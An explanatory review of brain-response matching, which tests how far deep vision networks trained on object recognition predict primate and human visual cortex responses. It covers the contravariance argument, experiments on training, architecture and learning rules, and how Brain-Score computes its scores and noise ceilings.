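# How well brain-response matching reveals the computations of learned vision models

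## The method and the inference it rests on

Brain-response matching is a method in computational neuroscience for testing accounts of how animals see. Researchers train an artificial neural network on a visual task, most often naming the object in a photograph. They show the same images to the network and to an animal or a person, and measure how well activity inside the network predicts the recorded brain activity. The networks that predict best become the leading accounts of what the visual system does. The online platform Brain-Score publishes the networks' scores.

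These networks are learned vision models, meaning that their rules for processing images came from training rather than from a programmer. Some name objects about as accurately as people do, but their inner workings are nearly as hard to follow as the brain's. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) reports that critics therefore worry that the networks mimic what the visual system achieves but don't help explain how it does so. The worry is fair, because a network may predict the recordings without processing images as the brain does.

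### The visual pathway and how researchers record from it

Signals from the eye pass through a relay in the thalamus to V1, the primary visual cortex. From there the ventral stream, the pathway most important for recognising objects, runs through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, or IT. Each neuron has a receptive field, the patch of the scene in which a stimulus can change its firing. Kar and DiCarlo (2023), in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition*, give these rough figures for the centre of gaze:

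| Area | Receptive field | Delay after the image appears | Patterns that drive its neurons well |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1 degree | 50 ms | edges and stripes at a given tilt |
| V2 | 2 degrees | 60 ms | textures |
| V4 | 4 degrees | 70 ms | curves |
| IT | 10 degrees | 90 ms | faces, bodies and other meaningful things |

The last column comes mostly from experiments with small sets of hand-made pictures. IT neurons respond in much more varied ways when tested with large sets of natural photographs.

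IT stands out for the form in which it holds information. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes IT activity as selective for an object's identity and tolerant of changes in its position, size, pose and background. Yamins adds, in *An Optimization-Based Approach to Understanding Sensory Systems*, that a simple decoder, little more than a weighted sum of IT responses, can recover an object's category, position, size or pose. The same decoder fails on V1. V1 must also hold this information, since it is in the image, but there it is tangled up with everything else.

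Researchers record from these areas in macaques by implanting electrodes that detect spikes, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. They typically count spikes in a short window, for instance from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the image appears, and average over repeated showings. For *An extensive dataset of spiking activity to reveal the syntax* (2025), Papale, Wang and colleagues recorded from V1, V4 and IT while macaques viewed more than 25,000 natural images. The repository entry for the data, NIN's *TVSD* (2024), lists about 22,000 images and two animals, so even a very large dataset of this kind covers very few animals. Kar and DiCarlo give three reasons for studying macaques: they recognise objects much as people do, their visual areas have human counterparts, and researchers can make recordings and interventions in them that nobody could carry out on people.

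Human studies mostly use functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that lag neural activity by seconds. It yields one value for each voxel, a small block of tissue containing a great many neurons. Whichever method is used, the data are averages of spikes or of a metabolic proxy for them, as Cao and Yamins stress. If the exact timing of spikes matters to vision, a model can leave it out without scoring worse in a comparison with averaged rates.

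### Deep vision networks

A deep network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units. A unit multiplies the activity of units below it by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. For an image $x$, the activity of unit $i$ is

$$n_i(x) = N\left[\sum_j a_{ji}\,n_j(x) + b\right]$$

where the $n_j$ are the inputs, the $a_{ji}$ their weights, $b$ a constant and $N$ the nonlinear function. Without $N$ the whole stack would collapse into a single linear step. Neurophysiologists use the same formula as a rough description of a real neuron, with firing rates in place of unit activity. It is an approximation, and Cao and Yamins reply to anyone who holds that against the networks that many analyses in experimental neuroscience lean on it too.

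Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same set of small filters at every position in the image, so a unit that responds to a tilted edge in one corner has counterparts at all other positions. Later steps pool neighbouring values, and units in higher layers respond to increasingly large parts of the image, as neurons do from V1 to IT. The brain almost certainly doesn't use one shared set of filters, but similar visual experience at each position could lead it to develop similar filters across positions.

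Training sets the network's weights. The network guesses the category of each photograph in a labelled set, commonly from a thousand options. An algorithm calculates how changing each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a very large set of images. People choose the task, the photographs and the architecture (such as the number of layers and the size of the filters), but not the features that the units learn to respond to, which researchers want to understand.

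### The goal-driven approach

By the mid-2000s, hand-built models explained responses in V1 fairly well but those in V4 and IT poorly. Fitting multi-layer networks directly to recordings did not help much, because the fitted networks matched responses to the images used in the fit but explained little of the response to new ones. This is unsurprising, since such a network has far more than 100,000 adjustable weights and the best electrode experiments of the time covered perhaps 10,000 images.

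To get around this, Daniel Yamins and James DiCarlo proposed in 2016 to train a network on a task that the animal itself must solve, freeze it, and only then compare it with the brain. Results from 2013 and 2014 had shown that networks optimised for recognising objects predicted IT responses better than earlier models. Labelled photographs are easier to obtain than neural recordings, which this method uses only at the end, to fit a mapping. The mapping is a function, usually linear, that turns the activity of model units into predicted neural responses. A model built this way is called a goal-driven model, and its makers choose its architecture, goal and learning rule.

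Yamins and DiCarlo also set three minimal criteria for a model of a sensory area. It must accept any image, which excludes theories that work only if a person first describes the picture. Its parts must map onto parts of the brain, for example one layer to V4 and a later one to IT. And it must predict, image by image, the responses of arbitrarily chosen neurons in each mapped area. They conceded that these criteria can conflict, since requiring a very fine mapping might rule out the models that can handle real photographs.

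None of the three requires the model and the brain to carry out the same operations. In his own chapter, Yamins claims only that a match far better than that of the control models is evidence about the constraints that shaped the visual system. Cao and Yamins argue that some of these networks describe a mechanism, which is a much stronger claim than that they predict well. They start from the philosophers Kaplan and Craver's standard that a model's variables must correspond to parts and activities of the real system, and the dependencies between variables to causal relations between those parts. They add that the model must run and reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain, and that researchers should map model to brain by the same principles they use to map one animal's brain to another's.

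### Function, representation and computation

Two systems can share three different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish them. For example, insertion sort and merge sort are programs that both sort lists of numbers. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and inserts it into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort orders the numbers within pairs, then merges pairs into ordered fours, and so on. The two return the same answer for every list, so they share an input-output function, but their intermediate arrangements usually differ. Given 5, 2, 4, 1, insertion sort passes through 2, 4, 5, 1 and merge sort through 2, 5, 1, 4.

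Those intermediate arrangements correspond to a representation, the pattern of activity that an image produces in a layer of a network or an area of the brain. The computation is the sequence of operations, and the features they use, by which the system gets from input to output. If both programs are given 3, 1, 2, 4, insertion sort holds 1, 3, 2, 4 after its first insertion, and merge sort holds the same list after its first pass. An observer who saw only that snapshot and the final answers would find them identical, but would be wrong to conclude that the programs work alike.

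The vision scientist David Marr distinguished computational, algorithmic and implementational levels of analysis. His computational level concerns what a system does and why, but "computation" in this report is closer to his algorithmic level. Sharing a computation does not require a brain and a network to match weight for weight. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, as finding understandable algorithms that simplify a network's low-level details while staying faithful to them. By that standard, a brain and a network could share a computation if one such algorithm were faithful to both.

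Kar and DiCarlo imagine a program that perfectly predicts human reports about any image. They guess that most neuroscientists would not accept its source code as an explanation of the mechanism, and note that infinitely many models could predict the behaviour. They would consider a program with modules that behave like V1, V2 and so on a better candidate, and one that builds those modules from simulated neurons better still. The most detailed candidate would include cell types and biophysics. They say that today's leading models do have simulated neurons but map onto the brain more coarsely, because a layer stands for a brain area without specifying how the area's neurons connect.

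### Five assumptions

The inference from "this network predicts the recordings" to "this network computes what the system of interest computes" is justified only if five assumptions are all true.

1. The task narrows the possible solutions. The fullest argument for this is in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* by Cao and Yamins (2021), under the name of the contravariance principle: the harder the task, the smaller and tighter the set of systems that solve it, and the likelier that any two good solutions resemble each other. They pair it with a "no-miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. There are vastly more ways to get the responses of V4 or IT wrong than right, so if a network trained only on labelled photographs gets them roughly right, it would be a wild coincidence for it to have nothing important in common with the brain. Untrained networks, layers assigned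 to the wrong area and idealised models that simply know the object's category all predicted worse. Those controls do show that prediction is hard. They do not show that every strong network works in the same way, and Cao and Yamins themselves allow that evolution may have faced different constraints, or settled by accident on one of several workable solutions.

2. The score tracks similarity of representation. There are several scores in use. Some measure how well a linear mapping predicts neural responses; representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by which pairs of images each treats as similar; centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry of their activity. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) observes that such measures often give conflicting pictures of the same systems. When they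 conflict, "the two representations are similar" has no settled meaning until somebody says in which respect.

3. Similar representations mean similar computations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed simple linear networks and found that representations can be similar where functions differ, and the reverse. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to report two features of its input, one easy and one hard. It got both right on new inputs, yet the easy feature accounted for over half of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%. Under RSA it looked very much like a network trained on the easy feature alone, so half of its job had all but vanished from the comparison. There is a case on the other side. Braun and colleagues also found that networks robust to noise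 in their weights have far less freedom in how they represent a task, and brains are noisy. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, similarity of representation puts bounds on how far the mechanistic accounts of two networks can diverge. The proof measures similarity by linear fits, which may describe some representations badly. So the assumption can hold, but someone has to show that the conditions for it do.

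4. The tested images stand for the untested ones. Experimenters do check predictions on images left out of the fit. Usually, though, those come from the same collection as the rest, and most experiments cover what Kar and DiCarlo call core object recognition: a view of under 200 milliseconds within the central ten degrees of vision. Their stated ambition is a model that is right for any pattern of light in that window, an effectively infinite set. The two sorting programs looked alike on one list and came apart on the next.

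5. What holds of the brain-matched model holds of the system one wants to explain. The recordings may come from two macaques while the theory concerns human vision. Kar and DiCarlo put the models' success at about half of the explainable variance in neural responses, explainable meaning what remains after discounting noise. A real difference in computation could sit in the other half. Where the system of interest is an artificial one, it may not even be the network that anyone compared with a brain.

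### Two uses of a good match

The older use of a match is to explain a brain with a network, which is practical because researchers can open the network, delete parts of it and run any number of images through it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish finding a mechanism inside a model from using the model to learn about the world, and argue that the latter always needs evidence from outside the model. They also warn that a layer can carry information that the network never uses. In their view, a mechanism found in a matched network is a precise hypothesis about the brain, which experiments on brains must then test.

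The other use of matching is to draw conclusions about a network from what is known about the brain. An engineer with an opaque model that finds pedestrians in camera images or tumours in scans may cite its similarity to the primate visual system to explain the model or to justify trusting it. The match has to support more here than it does in neuroscience. IT is itself poorly understood, so similarity to it cannot explain how the model works. People trust human vision because of its record, which is much better for everyday objects than for faint shadows on an X-ray. Engineers also retrain networks for their final task, which can change the features that produced the match score.

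## What training on a task contributes

The first of the five assumptions is that the training task rules out so many possible networks that those left resemble the visual system internally, as well as in their answers. The main argument for it is Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle. Experiments since 2014 have tried to measure how much of a network's match with the brain comes from the task and how much from the architecture, the training images or the mapping.

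### The argument from hard tasks

Cao and Yamins made their case informally. Broken into steps, it runs like this:

1. Among networks of a given size, fewer can solve a hard task than an easy one.
2. The fewer solutions there are, the more any two of them are likely to have in common.
3. Recognising objects despite changes in position, size, pose and background is hard enough to leave few solutions.
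4. Evolution shaped the primate visual system to solve this task or one much like it, and training shapes the network to solve it too.

If all four steps hold, a network trained to name objects will probably resemble the ventral stream on the inside.

Step 1 is hard to dispute when the hard task contains the easy one, since anything that solves the whole also solves the part. Step 2 is weaker, because a small set can still have very different members. Having to sort ten million numbers in a few seconds rules out insertion sort but leaves merge sort and quicksort, which rearrange the list in quite different ways. Networks can also reach similar results in different ways. Dong, Wang and Hu (2018), in their commentary on *Using goal-driven deep learning models to understand sensory cortex*, pointed to four networks that differed only in their random starting weights and reached almost the same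 accuracy with partly different features. Step 4 is difficult to check, because monkeys also have to judge distances, follow moving things and grab branches, and nobody knows how much each of these demands shaped IT.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) try to prove a version of step 2. They compare two networks, A and B, layer by layer, and define two degrees of agreement. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant turns the activity of A's layer into the activity of B's. They are strongly aligned if their units can be matched one to one, with the units in each pair behaving the same up to a rescaling. Weak alignment is normally much easier to achieve because a linear map can mix units freely.

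Their first theorem states that weak alignment at two neighbouring layers forces strong alignment for the units that the task uses. A unit with the common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero counts as used if the images drive its input both above and below zero and the next layer gives some weight to its output. Such a unit puts a kink in the next layer's activity wherever its input crosses zero, and a linear map cannot remove that kink. So if two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the nonlinearity, their kinks and the units that produce them must coincide.

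Task difficulty enters as $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of used units in layer $\ell$ with which any network of the given architecture can bring its error down to $\varepsilon$. If A's layer has $d_\ell$ units in total, then

$$\text{share of A's units with a partner in B} \;\ge\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

A task that needs 600 used units in a layer of 1,000 therefore guarantees partners for at least 60% of the layer, while one that needs only 10 guarantees them for at least 1%. Another theorem shows that if A and B agree up to a linear map at the last layer compared, and their layers contain no redundant units, then their units also match in the earlier layers, except for a vanishingly small set of weight settings.

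Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably "mathematically inevitable" for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that brains or real networks are minimal in their sense, or that training avoids the exceptional weight settings. They estimate informally that real networks use a moderate or high share of their units, but they haven't measured $m_\ell$ for any real task.

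The result is also difficult to apply to brains, because the backward theorem starts from agreement at the last layer. Two networks trained on the same labels may come close to such agreement, but a network and IT agree on roughly half of the explainable variance. The approximate version of the theorem tolerates some disagreement, but how much depends on constants that Yamins and Nayebi leave for later work. Until someone calculates them, the theorem makes convergence more plausible but doesn't guarantee it for any actual pair of network and brain.

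### The founding experiment

The evidence that launched the goal-driven approach came from Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*. They recorded from 168 IT sites and 128 V4 sites in two macaques. The test set had 5,760 images of computer-rendered objects from eight categories, including boats, chairs and faces. The objects varied widely in position, size and pose, and each appeared on a random background, so the background did not help identify the object.

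Yamins and colleagues then generated thousands of small convolutional networks, each one to three layers deep. Fifty-seven parameters set each network's architecture, including the number of layers, the receptive field sizes and the pooling rule. At this stage, they drew the filter weights at random, within bounds set by some of these parameters, rather than training them as is now usual. They varied the architecture but kept the test images, recordings and scoring method the same.

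Among 2,016 networks with randomly chosen parameters, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.55. The correlation was 0.78 among 2,043 networks from a search for good categorisation. Another search, for networks that predicted IT well, produced 1,876 more. The best categorisers, found without using neural data, predicted IT as well as the networks from this search. No single architectural parameter correlated with IT predictivity nearly as strongly as categorisation accuracy did.

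The next step was a larger, four-layer network called HMO, after the search procedure that built it (hierarchical modular optimisation). The search used a separate image set with different objects, categories and backgrounds. HMO categorised images as accurately as a decoder using the recorded IT sites. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly double the figure for the best earlier model. Its third layer predicted 51.7% in V4, against 34.1% for the best control. The V4 result is more striking because the search rewarded only the network's final answers, yet an intermediate layer came to resemble an intermediate brain area. A hypothetical observer with access to every category label explained essentially none of the variance in V4.

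Yamins and colleagues took this to mean that task performance and a hierarchical architecture both contribute to the match, and that neither is sufficient alone. That is a fair reading, but all their candidate networks were convolutional hierarchies, so the correlation can't show how much of the match such networks would achieve without any optimisation.

### What a network predicts before training

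Training on a task contributes quite a lot to how well a model predicts neural responses. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge, however, that good architectures with random weights often predict these responses well above chance, if typically less well than after training. This should not be very surprising, because a stack of random local filters still responds to contrast and preserves roughly where things are in the image.

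Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, measured how much training adds by comparing nine architectures in their random starting states with the same architectures after training on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million photographs in a thousand categories. They used RSA to compare the networks with functional MRI recordings from the human counterpart of IT in 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. The trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than the untrained ones. If this gain is relative, the untrained networks accounted for nearly two thirds as much variance as the trained ones. Storrs and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which untrained networks scored higher than trained ones.

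Claims about training should be based on how much better a trained model matches brain responses than an untrained model with the same architecture, because the trained model's raw score also includes the architecture's contribution.

Training can also change which layer best predicts each brain area. In *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks*, for most training tasks, the layer that best predicted V4 was higher than the one that best predicted V1, as the anatomy would suggest. An untrained network with the same architecture predicted both areas best from the same layer, and so did networks trained to find edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or locate vanishing points. Training seems to put the best-predicting layers in anatomical order only for some tasks.

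### Many networks, much the same score

Storrs and colleagues then fitted the networks to the brain data, and the result makes it hard to pick a best network. They adjusted the weight of different features within each layer, then the weight of each layer, and tested the fit on new images and new people. Reweighting matters because two networks can have the same features in different proportions. If both have detectors for edges at every tilt, but one has equal numbers of each and the other devotes most of its units to a single tilt, RSA would score them very differently.

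Fitting improved the match by 124%, a larger gain than training had given. After both training and fitting, all nine architectures did equally well, even though they ranged from 8 to 201 layers and from 1.24 million to 138 million parameters. Storrs and colleagues infer that the deep hierarchy of local nonlinear filters the networks share matters more than their differences. They also infer that ImageNet training doesn't readily give features the relative prominence they have in the brain.

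The nine networks may have tied because a hard task drove their different architectures to the same solution, as a supporter of contravariance could argue, or because 62 images and a flexible fit were not enough to distinguish different solutions. The experiment could not show what the task or the training images contribute, because all nine networks were trained on the same task with nearly the same images.

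Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) separated these factors in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. They chose 224 existing models so that they could compare groups that differed in only one respect, and scored them against functional MRI data from people. *Large scale benchmarking of diverse artificial vision models*, the preprint of this work, reports that architecture made little difference. Convolutional networks did about as well as transformers, which let distant patches of an image exchange information directly. The training objective also made little difference, even between learning from images alone and learning to match images with text. The set of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

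Conwell and colleagues also report that many models reached similarly high scores despite clear differences in their representations, and suggest that the standard methods of linking models to brains may be too flexible. This is a reason not to treat similar scores as a sign of convergence. If the task had forced all these models into one solution, their representations would have been similar too.

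The weak effect of the objective makes it harder to credit object naming in particular. Konkle and Alvarez had already shown in *Beyond category-supervision* that a network trained without category labels can predict human visual responses. Their network was self-supervised, meaning that it learned from unlabelled images, in this case by learning to represent individual images from different views of them. Cao and Yamins could reply that richer images make any objective harder, so the strong effect of the images could be an effect of difficulty. Testing that would require a measure of difficulty that applies across objectives, which Yamins and Nayebi list among the things the field still lacks.

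### Better accuracy, worse match

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argue in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the most accurate networks no longer match the brain best. In the Brain-Score data, the match with IT rose with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, where the best models explained around half of the neural variance. The match then fell as accuracy kept rising. If harder tasks and better performance push networks towards the brain's solution, the match should have kept improving.

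Another test used a separate set of recordings, made while monkeys fixated on different parts of natural images, and several hundred models from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision. All the models had been trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet (fine-tuning is further training after training on something else), which removes one source of variation, but they differed in architecture, size and earlier training. About 30% named objects as accurately as people, and four did better. The correlation between accuracy and neural match again changed from positive to negative. EVA-02, a 2023 model that was more accurate than people, matched IT no better than a small network from 2019.

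Linsley and colleagues think the newer models have found ways of recognising objects that primates don't use. To test this, they collected maps in which people had highlighted the parts of each photograph they considered most useful for recognition, and compared them with maps of the pixels that most affected each network's decision. Agreement rose with accuracy at first, then dropped steeply as the more accurate models came to depend on things like background textures and watermarks.

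The comparison across the library is observational. Newer models tend to be larger and trained on more data, and they often differ in architecture. None of the design choices that Linsley and colleagues examined explained the differences in neural match among the more accurate models. Their best evidence comes from an intervention in which they trained networks on ImageNet while also rewarding agreement with the human maps. The match with IT improved significantly, so the networks were capable of a better match than ordinary training had produced.

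When researchers trained more than 600 models under controlled conditions and scored them on V1, V2, V4, IT and behaviour, neural match levelled off as the models grew, rather than declining, while agreement with behaviour kept rising. This held across architectures and training sets. A plateau is easier to reconcile with contravariance than a decline is, because networks that had already converged on the solution the task demands would gain little from extra size. A decline suggests that the extra accuracy comes from something the brain doesn't do.

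Yamins and Nayebi still describe the match to brain responses as improving with task performance. Their theory allows exceptions, since a very large network might have many redundant units, and the last few points of ImageNet accuracy might come from using watermarks and backgrounds rather than from solving harder visual problems. Neither possibility has much direct evidence yet, but it no longer seems safe to choose a model just because it is the most accurate.

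Linsley and colleagues recommend training models on data and with learning principles closer to an animal's, and some recent models are trained this way. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 868 hours of video from cameras worn by young children. The network receives one frame and at most a tenth of a slightly later one, and predicts the rest of the later frame. They also trained the same architecture, with the same objective, on larger or more varied video collections. The version trained on the children's footage had most of the other versions' ability to judge depth, motion and object boundaries. Aw and colleagues report that its internal activity also aligns with neural responses.

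*Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* also found that a network trained to predict the near future matched recordings from mouse visual cortex more closely than the rival models did. That work concerns the dorsal pathway, which deals with motion, so it supports prediction as a general principle of vision more than it shows what shaped IT.

### The learning rule

A network and a brain could also learn similar representations in different ways. Nearly all the networks discussed so far learned by backpropagation, which works back from the output through the layers to find a gradient, the direction in which to change each weight. Researchers have long disputed whether the brain does anything similar.

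Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, varied the learning rule within one architecture, a stack of modules that each try to predict their own next input. One version learned by backpropagation. In another, each module learned only from its own prediction error, with no signal from the modules above. They trained both on natural video and compared them with human functional MRI responses to 515 images in seven visual regions. The local version beat two standard networks, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, in 7 of 14 comparisons and lost none significantly. The versions that used backpropagation won 16 of 28 comparisons and lost two. An untrained version did far worse than either. Both learning rules therefore produced good matches, so a good match doesn't show which rule produced it.

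Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, looked for signs of backpropagation itself in the brain. Some theories hold that the brain could carry out a version of backpropagation by sending learning signals down from higher areas to lower ones. If so, a network's gradients should predict brain activity, do so later than the network's activations, and follow a top-down order.

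Raugel and colleagues mainly tested DINOv3, a self-supervised network from Meta, and used seven other models as a check. To locate brain responses, they used functional MRI from eight people who had each seen 10,000 scenes. To time them, they used magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields many times a second, from four people who had seen 22,500 images.

As earlier work would suggest, activations from shallow layers best predicted early visual areas and peaked earlier, while those from deeper layers best predicted areas further from V1 and peaked later. The gradients also predicted brain activity, and they added predictive power beyond the activations, mostly in higher visual areas. But they did not follow the expected order. Deep-layer gradients best predicted the early areas, and gradients from all layers peaked at the same time as the last layer's activations. Both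 spatial trends were modest. The correlation between an area's distance from V1 and the depth of its best layer was 0.35 for activations and −0.27 for gradients.

Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may share representations while learning them by fundamentally different mechanisms. Their evidence against backpropagation in the brain came from the order of layers and times. Gradients also predicted brain activity significantly in all eight models, and these scores alone would have looked like evidence for backpropagation. The researchers acknowledge that neither recording method can resolve the separate layers of the cortex or individual synapses, where a learning signal would have to act. It is also unclear how much an adult's visual system learns from looking at even 10,000 or more photographs, so a learning signal could be present in infancy and too faint to find in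 these data.

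## How a match with neural responses is scored

The scores in the last section, such as the 48.5% of explainable variance in IT, come from a long calculation, and researchers make different choices at nearly every step. Brain-Score's version is a good example because many people use it to rank models. Its main measure, neural predictivity, is how well a mapping from a network's activity predicts neural responses to images that weren't used to fit the mapping.

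### Recording from both systems

Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) describe an early form of the procedure in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*. They used 2,560 images, each with one object pasted at random onto a natural background. Monkeys looked at the centre of a screen while each image appeared for 100 milliseconds, and electrodes recorded from 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. Averaging each site's firing over the usual time window and over repeated showings gives a table $Y$ with a row for each image and a column for each site.

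The network gets the same images, and the activity of the units in one of its layers fills a second table, $X$, with a row for each image and a column for each unit. Each row matches the row for the same image in the first table, but nobody knows in advance which unit, if any, corresponds to which neuron. A layer can have many thousands of units.

Scoring a match also requires choosing which layer to compare with each brain area. For most networks, Kubilius and colleagues used the layer that predicted the area best. Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli (2023), in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2*, also compared models by their best-fitting layers. Choosing the best layer is convenient, but it gives a network with hundreds of layers hundreds of chances to match the same recordings. Storrs and colleagues avoided this choice by fitting a weight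 to each layer, and for V1 the earlier layers received more weight, as one would hope.

A stricter option is to assign layers to areas beforehand. Kubilius and colleagues did this for their network, CORnet-S, which has four parts named after V1, V2, V4 and IT. They argue that a model should ideally come with its own assignment and leave nothing to adjust. CORnet-S didn't quite meet that standard, since they still picked its best-predicting time step and stopped its training when its Brain-Score was highest.

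### Fitting the mapping

A linear mapping predicts the response at each recording site as a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units. If there are more units than images, ordinary least squares can normally find weights that reproduce every recorded response exactly, including the noise. Such weights tend to predict new responses badly, so researchers restrict the fit.

Ridge regression does this by penalising large weights:

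$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \lVert Y - XW \rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2 = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $W$ holds the weights, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares, and a larger $\lambda$ pulls the weights towards zero. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tried five values of $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 100 and chose among them using only the training images. They first compressed each layer by replacing its units with random combinations of those units, using 6,862 combinations for a set of 3,000 images. This roughly preserves the distances between the patterns that different images produce, and the combinations don't depend on which images were used.

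Brain-Score's standard method is partial least squares (PLS). It builds 25 combinations of model units, each chosen to vary as closely as possible with the neural responses, and predicts the responses from those combinations alone. Before applying PLS, Kubilius and colleagues reduced each layer to its 1,000 largest patterns of variation to save time.

The experimenter tests the mapping on images that were not used to fit it. This involves splitting the images into ten groups, or folds, fitting the mapping on nine of them, predicting the responses to the tenth, and repeating until each fold has been the test set once. With 3,200 images, each fit uses 2,880 and each test uses 320.

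Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, write out the full calculation for Brain-Score's benchmark of 168 IT sites and 3,200 object images:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{f=1}^{10} \operatorname*{median}_{j} \; r_{j,f}$$

For site $j$ and fold $f$, $r_{j,f}$ is the correlation between the predicted and recorded responses to the held-out images. The score is the median of $r_{j,f}$ over sites, averaged over the ten folds and divided by the noise ceiling $c$, which is about 0.82 here.

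A correlation measures whether the predictions rise and fall with the responses. Predictions that are all twice as large as the responses, or all too high by the same amount, get the same correlation as perfect ones. Because the score is the median across sites, a network could also fail completely on a quarter of the sites and keep the same score, as long as its middle sites didn't change.

### The noise ceiling

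A neuron's response to the same image varies from one presentation to the next. Averaging over presentations removes some of this variation but never all of it, and no model can predict the rest. Noisier recordings therefore lower a model's correlation with the responses. Pospisil and Bair (2021), in *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, point out that even a model that explains a neuron's tuning perfectly can look poor for this reason alone.

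The noise ceiling is meant to correct for this. In Huang and colleagues' account of Brain-Score, it is the correlation between a site's average responses in one half of the recorded trials and those in the other half. If that correlation is 0.82, a model whose predictions correlate with the site's responses at 0.82 gets a final score of 1.

Strictly speaking, this isn't the highest score that a model could reach. Suppose that the part of a site's response that depends on the image has variance $S$, and that averaging half the trials leaves independent noise of variance $N$. Then

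$$\operatorname{corr}(\text{half 1}, \text{half 2}) = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(\text{perfect model}, \text{half 1}) = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S+N}}$$

A perfect model would correlate with the recordings more strongly than the two halves correlate with each other, because its predictions contain no noise. If the halves correlate at 0.82, a perfect model would reach about 0.91. Because scores are divided by 0.82, a final score of 1 means that the model predicts a site about as well as a second, equally noisy recording from that site would. Current models score well below 1, but dividing by 0.82 instead of 0.91 still inflates their scores slightly.

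Researchers who use functional MRI often estimate the explainable variance directly. Gallant Lab's *Compute the explainable variance* takes the variance of a voxel's signal within single repetitions of a stimulus and subtracts an estimate of the part that changes from one repetition to the next. The remainder is the variance due to the stimulus. Pospisil and Bair report that the field has many such corrections and no consensus on which is least biased.

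Experimenters can also exclude unreliable neurons before scoring. For one check on new images, Kubilius and colleagues recorded 288 neurons with electrodes that were probably near the end of their life, and kept the 86 neurons whose responses were most consistent. This is a sensible way to handle bad data, but the score then describes only the most reliable 30% of the neurons recorded.

### Correlation and variance

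Suppose a network's median held-out correlation is 0.51. Dividing by the ceiling of 0.82 gives about 0.62. Many papers instead report the share of explainable variance, which is the square of this ratio, or about 39%. The share would be about 32% if the ceiling were the 0.91 that a perfect model could reach. A paper could correctly describe the same fit as 0.62 or as 39%, and a reader who saw both might think they came from different models.

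Results are easy to rank wrongly when some are reported as correlations and others as variance explained. A correlation of 0.62 looks better than the 48.5% of variance explained that Yamins and colleagues reported in 2014, but 48.5% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70. Squaring the correlation to get variance explained also changes the apparent size of an improvement. Going from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the correlation but quadruples the variance explained, from 9% to 36%.

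Brain-Score has sometimes squared the ratio of the raw correlation to the ceiling and sometimes left it unsquared. The sample output in its installation guide has a raw correlation of 0.225, a ceiling of 0.816 and a final score of 0.076, which is the square of the ratio. The general scoring function in *Source code for brainscore_vision.benchmarks* divides by the ceiling without squaring, and the formula that Huang and colleagues give doesn't square either. Anyone comparing Brain-Score figures from different papers has to check which convention each paper follows.

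### Scores without a fitted mapping

Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, gets round the problem of matching units to neurons by comparing images with one another inside each system. If $x_i$ is the pattern of activity that image $i$ produces in the network and $y_i$ the pattern it produces in the brain, then a common version is

$$D^X_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(x_i, x_j), \qquad D^Y_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(y_i, y_j)$$

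$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}\left(D^X_{ij},\, D^Y_{ij}\right) \text{ over all pairs } i<j$$

The first line gives the dissimilarity of every pair of images in each system. The 62 images in Storrs and colleagues' study make 1,891 pairs. The second line measures whether the pairs that are dissimilar in the network are also dissimilar in the brain. Some researchers use a rank correlation in the second line, or measure dissimilarity by the Euclidean distance between patterns.

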